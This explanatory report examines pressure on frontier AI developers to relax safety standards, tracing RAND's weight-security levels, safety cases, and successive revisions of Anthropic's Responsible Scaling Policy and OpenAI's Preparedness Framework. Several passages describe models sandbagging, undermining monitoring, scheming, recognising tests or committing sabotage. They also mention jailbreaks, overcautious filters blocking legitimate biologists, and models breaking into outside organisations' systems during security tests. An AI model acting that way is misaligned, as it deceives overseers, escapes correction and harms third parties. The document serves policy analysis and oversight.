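# Pressure to redefine or lower AI safety standards that no developer can meet

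## What makes a safety standard unmeetable, and what can be done with it

AI safety standards are rules about how much danger an artificial intelligence system may pose, or about what its developer must do before building or releasing it. Governments write some of them, and AI companies write many for themselves. A few require more than any company can deliver while it keeps developing and selling its models. This creates pressure to change the standard rather than the company's plans, by moving the deadline, softening the wording, exempting someone, or accepting a published procedure in place of a safe result. Regulators and engineers faced the same pressure long before AI, over car exhaust, toxic air pollutants and the space shuttle's booster rockets.

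### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

The companies in question are frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. Many of their standards are in a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which model abilities the developer considers dangerous and what it will do when a model acquires them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a March 2026 commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

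Anthropic (2026) describes the core of its framework as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passes a capability threshold, a level of ability such as enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon, the company must bring in stricter safeguards. These are filters that block dangerous questions and answers, monitoring of how people use the model, and security for its weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that encode what it can do. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief who has them can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. An if-then commitment is easy to make because the threshold is still some way off and nobody yet knows what the promised safeguards will involve.

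A developer can also argue for a model's safety directly with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) traces the method to industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and adds that there is little clarity about what a case for a frontier model would look like. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the possible arguments into four categories. The simplest, total inability, is that the model could not cause a catastrophe whatever anyone did with it. A developer can no longer argue this once its models gain dangerous abilities, and must then make a harder argument, such as that its controls would stop a dangerous model from causing a catastrophe.

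Standards can also be divided into outcome duties and process duties. An outcome duty requires a result, such as keeping risk below a stated level or preventing a given class of thief from stealing the model's weights. A process duty requires steps, such as assessing, documenting, publishing or auditing, whatever the result. Unmeetable standards tend to be outcome duties, because a company can nearly always carry out required steps such as writing a report. From here on, "unmeetable" describes a standard that no developer can satisfy, or show that it satisfies, while going ahead with development or deployment. The definition includes going ahead because a developer can comply with almost any standard by not deploying.

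### Four meanings of "cannot"

When a company claims that it cannot meet a standard, it may mean any of four things:

- Nobody has the technical means at present, at any price.
- The means exist or are within reach, but building, hiring or inventing will take longer than the deadline allows.
- The company could do it, but only at a cost that would put it behind its rivals.
- The system may well be safe, but no available test can settle whether it is.

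These complaints call for different answers. If developers need more time, a later deadline may be enough. If compliance would put them at a cost disadvantage, applying the same rule to their rivals reduces the problem, because the rivals then bear the expense too. A standard that no developer can meet today is not necessarily a mistake. Legislators sometimes adopt a technology-forcing standard, which they deliberately set beyond existing technology so that industry will invent what is missing.

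In practice the complaints get mixed together, and a company has some incentive to call a standard impossible when it is only expensive. The security of model weights is a good example of this mixing.

### Security against the most capable states

RAND's report introduced a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers a system should withstand. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and, with the experts' help, estimated which attackers could carry out each one. They then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers make it necessary.

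| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
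| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | Limits on data output built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. Companies could not buy the necessary equipment, and off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined state. RAND had left out measures that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so it did not mean that SL5 depended on unknown science.

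Meeting SL5 would also be hard to prove. RAND defined the four lower levels by what a system "can likely thwart", but SL5 by what it "could plausibly be claimed to thwart". The experts disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest states. If a company installed every SL5 measure on the list, some experts would still doubt that it had achieved anything.

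By 2026 the technical position had changed. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that began work in March 2025, wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), is designed against an adversary equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and budgets of up to $1 billion. The draft focuses on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. It places model weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media, which may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Commercial chips also fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell relies on the host processor to keep a model's memory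 isolated, and commercial designs do not account for physical attack.

Thiergart and colleagues leave three large questions open: whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect data that an adversary has poisoned, and whether long-distance links can withstand a state's attack at all. Much of SL5 that was once considered impossible now seems achievable, though not before 2028, but the standard may still prove impossible to meet on those three points.

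RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, claims that proven technology is enough to build an SL5 data centre today, provided that the centre only runs models that have already been trained. Such a centre would need limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The paper recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Builders have yet to test the design, and the paper calls for detailed design and prototyping to begin. The 2024 verdict now needs qualifying, because an isolated centre that runs a finished model looks buildable. The paper's claim does not extend to a company that trains models, experiments on them daily and sells access over the internet.

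Frontier developers appear to be well below SL5. In the talk *Security* in May 2025, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps some SL4 work at the most advanced. This was her own guess, since the companies do not publish their level. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks SL3 into 262 controls that a developer could put in place within six to twelve months. The American standards agency, NIST (2026), put both the SL3 standard and the SL5 draft on the programme of a July workshop, along with a data centre framework from its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Official work is still at an early stage, though. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a public draft from the same month, analyses threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations.

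Much of the remaining obstacle is deciding who pays. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that no single company can handle the threats from hostile states, and call for public investment in protections that no company can justify commercially. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and could profit from the advice; they disclosed this, and RAND asked its reviewers to look for any effects. Authors with other employers also want government involvement. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach Security Level 5 (SL5), and Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should take responsibility for these companies' security rather than leave it to private business decisions. On this view,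 no company can reach SL5 alone, but it may be achievable with government help. When Anthropic explained in February 2026 why it was restructuring its framework, it quoted RAND's 2024 conclusions that SL5 was not currently possible and would likely require help from the national security community.

### Safety that nobody can demonstrate

A developer may have every safeguard it can think of and still be unable to show that they suffice. Anthropic had a mild form of this problem when assessing whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models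 are already available.

The difficulty grows if the model itself might interfere with the tests. In sketches of possible safety cases from 2024, researchers at Anthropic considered a situation in which developers cannot rule out that a model is able to underperform on purpose or undermine their monitoring. A low score then no longer shows that the model lacks the ability being tested.

The problem is most severe for high-assurance safety cases, which would have to show, in a form that outsiders can audit, that an AI system is very unlikely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In January 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt forecast that companies would probably fail to produce such cases for systems that outperform the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He put the chance of success below 20 percent if those systems arrived within four years.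 His threshold for high assurance was a total risk of perhaps less than 0.25 percent over the company's lifetime.

Greenblatt thought that a company would very likely need SL5 to meet that bar, because a stolen model can do harm that its developer no longer controls. The company would also have to deal with scheming, in which a model conceals its real aims from the people who train and test it. Even if nearly all the evidence came out favourably, which he thought unlikely, he expected about a 3 percent probability of scheming to remain, and reaching 0.25 percent would take a further reduction of more than tenfold. Restrictions and monitoring tight enough to contain even a scheming model might provide that reduction, but he saw perhaps a 40 percent chance that a tenfold reduction by this method would be infeasible for a company that had to stay competitive. Earlier AI systems might speed up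 the research, adding six years' worth of work by his optimistic estimate, but most of that work would come from systems powerful enough to need a safety case of their own.

These figures are one researcher's judgments, and he conceded that any estimate of scheming depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who starts with a much lower one will find the standard easier to meet. But the reasoning does not depend on the exact numbers. A company might have a model that is 80 percent likely to be harmless and no way to learn whether it actually is.

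Greenblatt thought a looser standard, a safety case for 5 percent risk, would be more feasible, but it would probably still require SL5, and he expected it to have little effect on what companies do. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports his view alongside a different objection, that making safety cases may distort researchers' thinking because they have to argue why a model is safe.

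Anthropic's later publications fit the forecast. Its framework used to promise that once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, the company would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund report that the 2026 version drops this promise and recommends that the whole industry produce a "strong argument" at a redefined, higher threshold. Anthropic now commits to producing Risk Reports every three to six months, a practice that grew out of a Safeguards Report of May 2025. Each Risk Report includes an estimate of the overall danger, but the company may proceed even if it judges the danger across the industry unacceptable. The reports are therefore useful, but they don't provide assurance that the risks are acceptable. The change also doesn't prove that an affirmative case was impossible, since a company can choose not to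 attempt something it could have done.

### Comply, stop, breach or change

A developer that cannot meet a binding standard can find a way to comply after all, stop until it can comply, go ahead in breach, or get the standard changed. Anthropic had told the public that it would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund saw three options for the company: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use an escape clause already in the text, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last. The escape clause is an awkward case because a developer that uses one does not breach the standard, having written the change into it in advance.

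A developer that writes its own rules rarely wants to break them openly, since it can amend them instead with some damage to its reputation. A company bound by law has to persuade a legislator, a regulator or a court to change the rules. In both cases, there are six main ways to change a standard.

1. Postpone it: the requirement stays the same and the date moves.
2. Redefine the threshold or the measure: the trigger moves up, or an easier test replaces a harder one.
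3. Narrow its scope: some risks, models or uses drop out of the rule.
4. Turn it into a process duty: the developer must carry out steps and no longer has to achieve the result.
5. Grant a waiver: a named party gets permission not to meet a standard that stays in force for others.
6. Make it depend on rivals: a competitor clause lets a developer lower its safeguards, or hold back stronger ones, according to what other developers do.

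Competitor clauses usually rely on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to what others already impose. The argument is that if a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, a second such model adds little risk. But every developer can reason this way about the others, so the total risk may rise even though each company truthfully reports a small addition.

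Some of these methods suit some complaints better than others. Postponement helps a company that needs more time, but it doesn't help one whose tests can't show whether it meets the standard, unless better tests arrive before the new deadline. A process duty suits that company better, because it can at least publish what it does not know. A competitor clause addresses the fear of falling behind. When the remedy goes beyond the complaint, as when a company asks for more time and gets a permanent duty to file reports, something other than the impossibility of meeting the standard probably influenced the result.

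## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic calls its frontier safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records most of the changes and the company's reasons for them. Over these versions, Anthropic added capability thresholds and outside checks, and gave up the promise the policy was best known for, to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models.

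### The promise and its first revision

The first version sorted models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting on their own. Each level required its own safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models needed safeguards it did not have ready. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

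Version 2.0 followed on 15 October 2024. Anthropic kept the central promise but changed much of the detail. Under the first version, a model capable of autonomous replication, meaning it could keep itself running and copy itself without human help, needed ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 redefined this threshold as a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparations. The company said it had chosen the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and no longer thought such abilities called for ASL-3. But it also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

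Some of the other changes relaxed requirements that Anthropic had already missed. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Anthropic had also promised a sixfold buffer, a margin of computing power between the models it had tested and the point at which a model might become dangerous. In one domain its tests were not designed to establish that margin, since no available technique could predict it with confidence. Version 2.0 asked for informal estimates instead. The buffer was a minor standard and Anthropic judged that the lapse carried minimal risk, but this is an early case of the company relaxing a requirement because it could not show that it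 had complied.

Version 2.0 of the policy also widened Anthropic's escape clause. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and thereby put the world at serious risk. Anthropic's stated reason was that it would then be adding little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The first version had required something like a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, but under version 2.0 a careless commercial rival could be enough. This competitor clause was in the policy for sixteen months before the rewrite that angered Anthropic's critics.

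### Two changes before ASL-3 took effect

In spring 2025 Anthropic was close to having a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. It had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, so an ASL-3 model would have required it to define the tests for ASL-4. In version 2.1 of the policy, of 31 March, Anthropic replaced this promise with a commitment to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. It argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and split its AI research threshold into one level for automating the work of a junior researcher and a higher one for dramatically accelerating AI progress.

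Version 2.2, of 14 May, changed a footnote about which potential model thieves the ASL-3 security standard covers. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", employees working for a capable foreign government. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

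Anthropic gave substantive reasons for narrowing the scope. It argued that the biological threat behind ASL-3 involved large numbers of people gaining access to a model without its filters, and that this was more likely to happen through jailbreaks, which talk a model out of its restrictions, than through theft. Few employees were capable of stealing the weights anyway. It also argued that the danger from automated AI research lay in sabotage by the models themselves, which generally did not depend on theft. The argument about employees is weaker than it looks, because one thief who publishes the weights gives everyone an unfiltered model. Still, a company can reasonably decide that a first security upgrade need not stop every attacker. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic removed some of the most difficult attackers from the standard just before it had to comply.

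### The 2026 rewrite

The policy next came under strain over the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, which required Anthropic to make its affirmative case once a model reached it. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than the previous one.

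Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had an interest in the new version, defended the change in a personal capacity. He said the old rules distorted risk assessment by creating pressure to declare a dangerous capability absent, since declaring it present would commit the company to safeguards it might be unable to provide. The February announcement shows that Anthropic was using judgement to settle a question that might soon determine whether it was free to continue, which is the situation Karnofsky was worried about. It does not show that anyone slanted a finding.

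Anthropic had not yet specified what ASL-4 and ASL-5 would require, and it acknowledged that it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy. Outsiders could hardly have detected such a redefinition, because they would have had no earlier text to compare it with. Anthropic chose not to do this, reasoning that it would defeat the purpose of the policy, and restructured the policy in public instead.

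The old promise still stood in the opening sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). With Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the company separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do, and it made no unconditional promise about the second. The policy sets the two side by side in a table with a row for each capability threshold. This is a condensed form of the table as it stood in July 2026:

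| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Standing in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detecting the threat | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security around SL4 |
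| Misaligned AI with extensive access to sensitive systems | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating AI research, or dramatically accelerating it | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering state-backed users, insiders up to the chief executive and the models themselves, probably with security around SL4 |

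Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation continuously for known weapons and misaligned AI, but does not guarantee this. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in good practice. The policy therefore recommends SL4 security for every developer, but does not commit Anthropic to reaching it alone.

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew the promise before it ever had to stop. In terms of the earlier senses of "cannot", its main complaint was that it would fall behind rivals, together with doubt that anyone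 could demonstrate safety at the higher levels.

### What replaced the promise

The new policy relies on three instruments: a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular Risk Reports and a set of commitments that depend on competitors.

The Roadmap lists dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes them as public goals that it will grade itself against, rather than hard commitments. It also promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious merely because the company cannot achieve it. This promise addresses the kind of pressure that produced version 3.0, but it only commits Anthropic to try.

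According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters by 1 January 2027. The method was meant to match all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological filters since April. The company still displays the original wording and target date, so anyone can check whether the goal changed. The only evidence given that the automated system outperforms the bounty hunters is Anthropic's own comparison.

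Risk Reports are the heavier obligation, and each one covers the company's public models and its most significant internal ones. For every threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, state whether it has crossed the relevant threshold and whether it is meeting the industry recommendation, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misaligned models runs to about sixty pages and rests on eight claims, among them that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists ways these claims might be wrong, including that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

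The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what to do next. If they rely heavily on marginal risk, they need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance. In that case, they must also publish what they know about competitors' safeguards and what they have done to seek regulation. The policy sets no level of risk at which they must stop, so the Risk Report replaces the older duty to achieve an outcome with a duty to follow a process.

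Appendix A contains what remains of the old promise. In it, Anthropic makes commitments for three scenarios, which depend on "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.
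- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but it need not delay anything.

None of these scenarios requires Anthropic to wait in a close race against at least one careless rival. Anthropic describes this kind of race, probably the most dangerous kind, when explaining why it abandoned its unilateral promise. It would also struggle to qualify for the scenario in which it leads. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, observed that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up would be hard to find.

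### Broken promise or honest correction

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on its dangers, accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Karnofsky, who had expected some of this criticism, replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself so that it could not give in later.

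The escape clause was there from the start, and anyone who read the footnotes knew that the promise was conditional. But Anthropic put the promise in the first sentence of its summary and the escape clause in a footnote, and readers were entitled to take the first sentence seriously. The clause applied only if a rival was endangering the world by passing a threshold without safeguards, and Anthropic amended the policy without claiming that this had happened. That counts against the defence that it merely exercised a right it had reserved. In Anthropic's favour, a company can more easily be honest about changing a rule before the rule binds than when a valuable model is ready for release.

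Williams and Freund preferred an open change to a promise kept only on paper, but their verdict on the rewrite was mixed. They welcomed the Roadmap and the Risk Reports for making Anthropic's work more visible, though they noted that both depend largely on the company's own reporting. Their main fear was that other companies might cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They thought the net effect would depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how its rivals respond.

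The argument returned in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the rewrite among the actions that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was. He said it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company could not provide enough assurance about risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and answered with a list of his own. The list includes filters against biological misuse so strict that they block legitimate biologists and send customers to competitors. It also includes the slow release of the Mythos models, which the company had in February but did not make generally available until June. Amodei estimates that Anthropic lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

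If his account is right, these decisions were expensive and are evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety. They don't address Calvin's complaint that outsiders once had a rule to hold the company to and now have to trust its judgement. Mowshowitz thought it "amazingly great" that Amodei had replied at such length, but still found the company frustrating.

### Moving the thresholds

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and not all of these revisions loosened it. In version 3.2, of 29 April, the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The other three revisions changed when the policy's stronger measures apply, or who can see the evidence.

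Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 of the policy, on 26 May. Under the 2025 policy, a model crossed the threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Under version 3.3, a model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting the specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading experts. Anthropic said it made the change to match the threshold more closely to the threat it was concerned about. On 9 June, it published the system card, or safety documentation, for its new model Claude Mythos 5. The company found that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold.

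That finding would have been hard to state under a test of significant help, but it is coherent under a test of replacing an expert, since a tool can speed up a specialist's work without making the specialist unnecessary. Any answer to whether Mythos 5 crossed the line therefore has to specify which test it uses. The order of events does not show why Anthropic changed the wording, and the new test may well describe the danger better. Anthropic disclosed the revision in a section of its August Risk Report.

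The AI research threshold changed twice. Version 3.0 referred to AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the speed at which models improve or only the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, of 2 April, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is harder to reach because progress also depends on factors such as computing power. In the policy's example, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain from computing power and better algorithms combined, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain, as much as two normal years.

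Version 3.4, of 8 July, addressed the case where AI tools greatly speed up progress but other sources of progress decline, so the overall pace stays level. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admitted had "proven difficult to operationalize". A crossing now requires the company to observe or expect twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. AI must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Both revisions redefined a threshold and settled an ambiguity in favour of a later trigger.

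The trigger did not stay out of reach for long. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had crossed the threshold. It then invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, to examine the question with eleven weeks of unusually deep access. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). Three unreleased models contributed to the acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

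METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration at the time. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not write the review, as saying that, from her reading of the report and the policy, the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

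Five days after METR's review, Anthropic agreed in part. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. He points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

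Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and its Appendix A commitments to delay also depend on such models. A determination about expected progress does not establish when those duties begin. Under the 2025 policy, by contrast, a model capable of dramatically accelerating AI progress would have required stronger safeguards before Anthropic could continue.

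Outsiders also have trouble checking any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), rested on much less evidence, because the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

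Redactions matter more since version 3.4 because fewer employees see the full Risk Reports. Anthropic used to share unredacted reports with all staff who held a regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted version, because some of the evidence is highly sensitive and the company is growing. The policy relies on employees who see the full report to object if the public version misleads. They can still do so, but they are now a smaller and more selected group. Version 3.4 also commits Anthropic to disclosing every redaction in the public report, which it had previously done voluntarily.

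### Pauses that the policy did not require

In version 3.1, Anthropic had made explicit that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it paused several times in 2026. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured security tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. None of the scenarios in Appendix A called for either measure.

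A longer delay followed in the autumn. On 30 November Amodei wrote in an essay that Anthropic had raised the standards it required of itself before training its next generation of models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company postponed the start of training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the same essay as announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which differs from delaying training.

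These decisions weaken any claim that competition makes stopping impossible. Anthropic stopped some of its work in the summer and postponed its next model in the winter, at a time when Amodei considered six weeks a substantial loss. But each time the company chose when to stop and for how long, and it could expect to resume soon. The promise it withdrew in February had no time limit and might have kept it waiting for years while others went ahead. In the November essay, Amodei asked for legislation that would let regulators block the training, internal use and release of models, including Anthropic's, whose risks they judge unacceptable.

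## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the first model rated Critical

No model had yet required Anthropic to stop development when the company withdrew its promise to do so. OpenAI still had a similar rule in force when one of its models reached the highest danger level, Critical, in the summer of 2026. The rule is part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. Under both versions, a model that reaches Critical can require OpenAI to halt development.

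### From a ceiling on risk to sufficient safeguards

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company would score its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy, which covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself or do research without human help. It would score each model with and without safeguards. OpenAI could not release a model that still scored high with safeguards. If a model still scored critical, the company could develop it further only to make it safer.

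One of OpenAI's worked examples resembles the events of 2026. In it, staff forecast that a model will reach critical cyber ability within six months, once its training ends. OpenAI stops the training until safeguards bring the score down to high. If OpenAI can find a qualified outside auditor, the auditor confirms the new score before work continues.

The rule was strict, but it relied on a weak measurement. OpenAI planned to produce the second score by repeating its tests with the safeguards switched on. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, objects that safeguards usually work when a tester asks a dangerous question directly, but users can get around them with jailbreaks. A model trained to refuse could therefore score well and still be dangerous when used by someone who knows how to jailbreak it. OpenAI promised to test for the worst case it knew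 of, but the 2023 standard was probably easier to meet formally than its wording suggests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer scores the risk that remains after safeguards. It rates only a model's capability, at two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model opens an unprecedented new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it needs them during development too. OpenAI had not worked out what the Critical safeguards would be, so for each area it wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

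| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Risk of medium or lower after safeguards | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm |
| Condition for developing a Critical model further | Safeguards that bring the risk down to high or lower | Safeguards specified to a Critical standard, and sufficient during development |
| Critical cyber ability | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in all software projects, or planning and executing new kinds of attack on hardened targets | The same, but in many hardened critical systems instead of all software projects |
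| Critical autonomy | Surviving and replicating in the wild, escaping with its own weights, or doing AI research unaided | Fully automated AI research only |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it |

Some changes made the framework stricter. The cyber threshold became easier to reach because a model no longer had to be able to break into all software, which made it harder for OpenAI to argue in 2026 that its model fell short. OpenAI also began to plan for misaligned models inside the company, a danger it had covered in one sentence in 2023. But in other areas, the halt now covers less. A model that can replicate itself no longer triggers it. A model that enables anyone to make a known biological weapon would now be rated High, so it no longer triggers the halt either.

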